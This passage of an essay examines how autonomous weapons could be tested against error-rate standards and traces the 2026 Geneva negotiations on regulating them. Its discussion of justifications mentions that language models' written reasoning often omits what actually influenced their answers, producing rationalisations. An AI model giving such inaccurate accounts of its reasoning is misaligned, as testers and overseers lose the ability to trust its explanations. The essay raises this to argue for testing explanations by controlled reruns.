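Suppose an army nevertheless settles on one in 1,000. It tests the weapon on people it must not attack, and the weapon spares all of them. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below one in 1,000, the army needs enough trials, $n$, that a weapon with exactly that error rate would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

$$(1-0.001)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

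More generally, an army needs about $3/p$ trials without an error to show that errors are rarer than $p$. For one in a million, that is about three million trials. If the weapon makes one error, the army can still show that errors are rarer than one in 1,000, but it needs about 4,740 trials in total.

This test would often fail weapons that meet the standard. A weapon with a true error rate of one in 2,000, half what the standard allows, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without an error. After a failure, the manufacturer would want to adjust the software and try again. But if it submitted ten versions, each with a true error rate of one in 1,000, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed by luck. A regulator would therefore need to know about the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

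Comparing the weapon with soldiers takes even more trials. If soldiers wrongly attacked one civilian in 100 and the weapon one in 200, testers would need roughly 4,700 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The soldiers would also know that nobody was going to shoot them, so they might not behave as they would in combat.

The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the army holds 3,000 trials in 30 villages, 100 in each. People in one village tend to dress alike and carry similar tools, so if the weapon errs about one of them it will probably err about others. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation $\rho$, and for $m$ trials per village the effective number of trials is roughly

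$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho$ at 0.1, the 3,000 trials provide only as much information as about 275 independent ones. A perfect score would then show that errors are rarer than about one in 90. Visiting more villages would help much more than running more trials in the same ones.

The trials must also represent the place where the army will use the weapon, which is very difficult in war. Fighters change their clothes and tactics when they learn what a weapon detects. Residents flee, so the mix of people changes. Surrenders are rare, and staging many of them with real soldiers is too dangerous. Actors who raise their hands on a training ground will probably do it more clearly than frightened men in smoke. Often nobody finds out who a man on film was, so testers can't score the trial.

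An army could collect more realistic trials by flying the weapon unarmed over a real battlefield and recording whom it would have attacked. These trials would include real weather, clothing and confusion. Investigators would still have to establish who those people were, and people may behave differently towards a machine that hasn't started shooting. In particular, they would have little reason to surrender to it. Even so, if a manufacturer claimed a low error rate without trials of this kind, its customers would have to take much of that claim on trust.

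### Checking a missile, a governor and a language model

These difficulties bear unequally on Moor's two kinds of agent. For an implicit agent, engineers can divide the claim that it will spare protected people into smaller claims and check each one. Take the missile that attacks one type of naval radar. It could strike a protected ship if its sensor mistakes another signal for that radar, if it leaves its permitted area, or if a protected ship inside the area carries the same radar. Suppose that the chances of these are one in 10,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100. The chance of a wrongful strike is then at most

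$$0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0102$$

Engineers can test the sensor in a laboratory against every radar they can obtain, and perhaps prove that the navigation software never permits a course out of the area. Neither would reduce the total risk much, since nearly all of it comes from the commander's information about shipping. This helps people who think that design and limits on use are enough, because they can see where to focus their effort. It also means that the manufacturer alone can't certify the weapon.

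Engineers can prove some properties of an explicit agent built from rules, but a proof about Arkin's governor would assume that its targets are labelled correctly. The sampling problem still applies fully when they test the software that supplies those labels.

For explicit agents in general, Moor suggested comparing their decisions with the judgements of competent people and then examining how well the agents could justify those decisions. Suitable cases already exist. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops at which diplomats worked through scenarios from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The scenarios describe realistic operations in different kinds of armed conflict and include legal questions, which a machine could answer too. Because the scenarios are written, they would test the machine's understanding of the rule but not its perception. Once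 published, they could also end up in a language model's training data.

The comparison also needs judges who agree. If military lawyers split six to four on a case, a machine that gives the majority's answer isn't clearly right. And if the machine and the lawyers make the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a stricter form of comparison in 2000, the comparative moral Turing test. A judge reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did, without knowing which is which, and says which acted less morally. The machine passes if the judge doesn't pick it more often than the person. Because the judge sees only actions, the machine gains no advantage from eloquence. But a machine compared with a bad soldier could pass while behaving just as badly.

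Justifications could help fill the gap if they reported the real causes of a decision, such as that the machine spared a man because he was surrendering and not because he stood near a church. But a justification can be a rationalisation, composed to fit a decision that had other causes. People rationalise too, and language models' written reasoning often omits what influenced their answers. A court can cross-examine a soldier about his account, while testers can check a machine's by rerunning the case thousands of times with one detail changed, such as whether the man's hands are raised, and seeing whether the decision changes as the explanation implies.

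A weapon's justifications are therefore useful mainly as predictions to test. A weapon that produces none can still be judged by its record, which seems to be better evidence than justifications when the weapon is used to kill people.

### What the rules require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not specify an error rate or a method of testing. The state reviews its own weapon and need not publish the result. It is also unclear how large a software update must be before the state has to repeat the review, which matters if an engineer can replace the weapon's target profile in a few hours.

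The United States, which is not bound by Article 36, has its own policy in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Under the January 2023 version, a weapon's design must leave its commanders and operators able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the system under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

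Much of this is sensible, given the sampling problem. But the directive, like Article 36, leaves open how many errors are too many, and it lets the department that wants the weapon judge the evidence.

States in Geneva tried to agree on a draft text that would go further. In a March 2026 statement, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reminded them that Article 36 reviews are a legal obligation and urged them to make the draft's other measures legally binding too. Acheson (2026) records in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants in earlier consultations had objected to the draft presenting legal reviews and testing as mere recommendations.

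According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in an attack nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. It called for testing in realistic and varied environments, and for weapons that were adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It no longer contained an earlier restriction to objects that are military by nature, and it did not ban targeting people.

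The expert group adopted the final version of its text on the night of 4–5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on late changes, and that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development. The first four are most of the properties a tester would want to measure. The text keeps a requirement of human control and judgement, and restrictions on weapons that can't comply with the law, but Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that it is not binding.

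The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the result monumental at a later meeting, according to the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and expected effects in different circumstances. This requirement keeps part of the idea of predictability, but claiming to understand a weapon is easier than showing that it errs less than once in 1,000 cases.

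The debate on distinction was mostly about how to refer to existing international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war. In another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Britain proposed a sentence requiring states to follow, in particular, "the IHL principles and requirements of distinction, proportionality, and precaution in attack". This would restate a duty states already have, but it would not specify what evidence would show that a weapon lets them fulfil it.

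Participants in the same debate disagreed about what people have to control. One proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that an air defence system may have only seconds to respond, so no human could intervene meaningfully. The Red Cross took a middle position, saying that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon but does require people to control its effects in each attack. This seems right, and it makes testing more important, because a person who can't intervene can control the effects only by knowing beforehand what they will be.

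Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations that show how little effect the text may have. According to the UN transcript of the final session, its delegate said that every "must" only reflected a state's existing obligations. Türkiye isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, so it would base its legal reviews on its own obligations. It also rejected any reading that would make states share source code or training data, which outside testers might well need.

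The Seventh Review Conference of the weapons convention met in Geneva in November 2026 and gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. A binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one, and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people.

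Most states seem to want more. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 had supported negotiations on binding rules by September, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. But *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, describes Russia as the main obstacle in November and points out that the convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Restoring the deleted words on predictability and reliability would therefore need the consent of the states that insisted on weakening the text.
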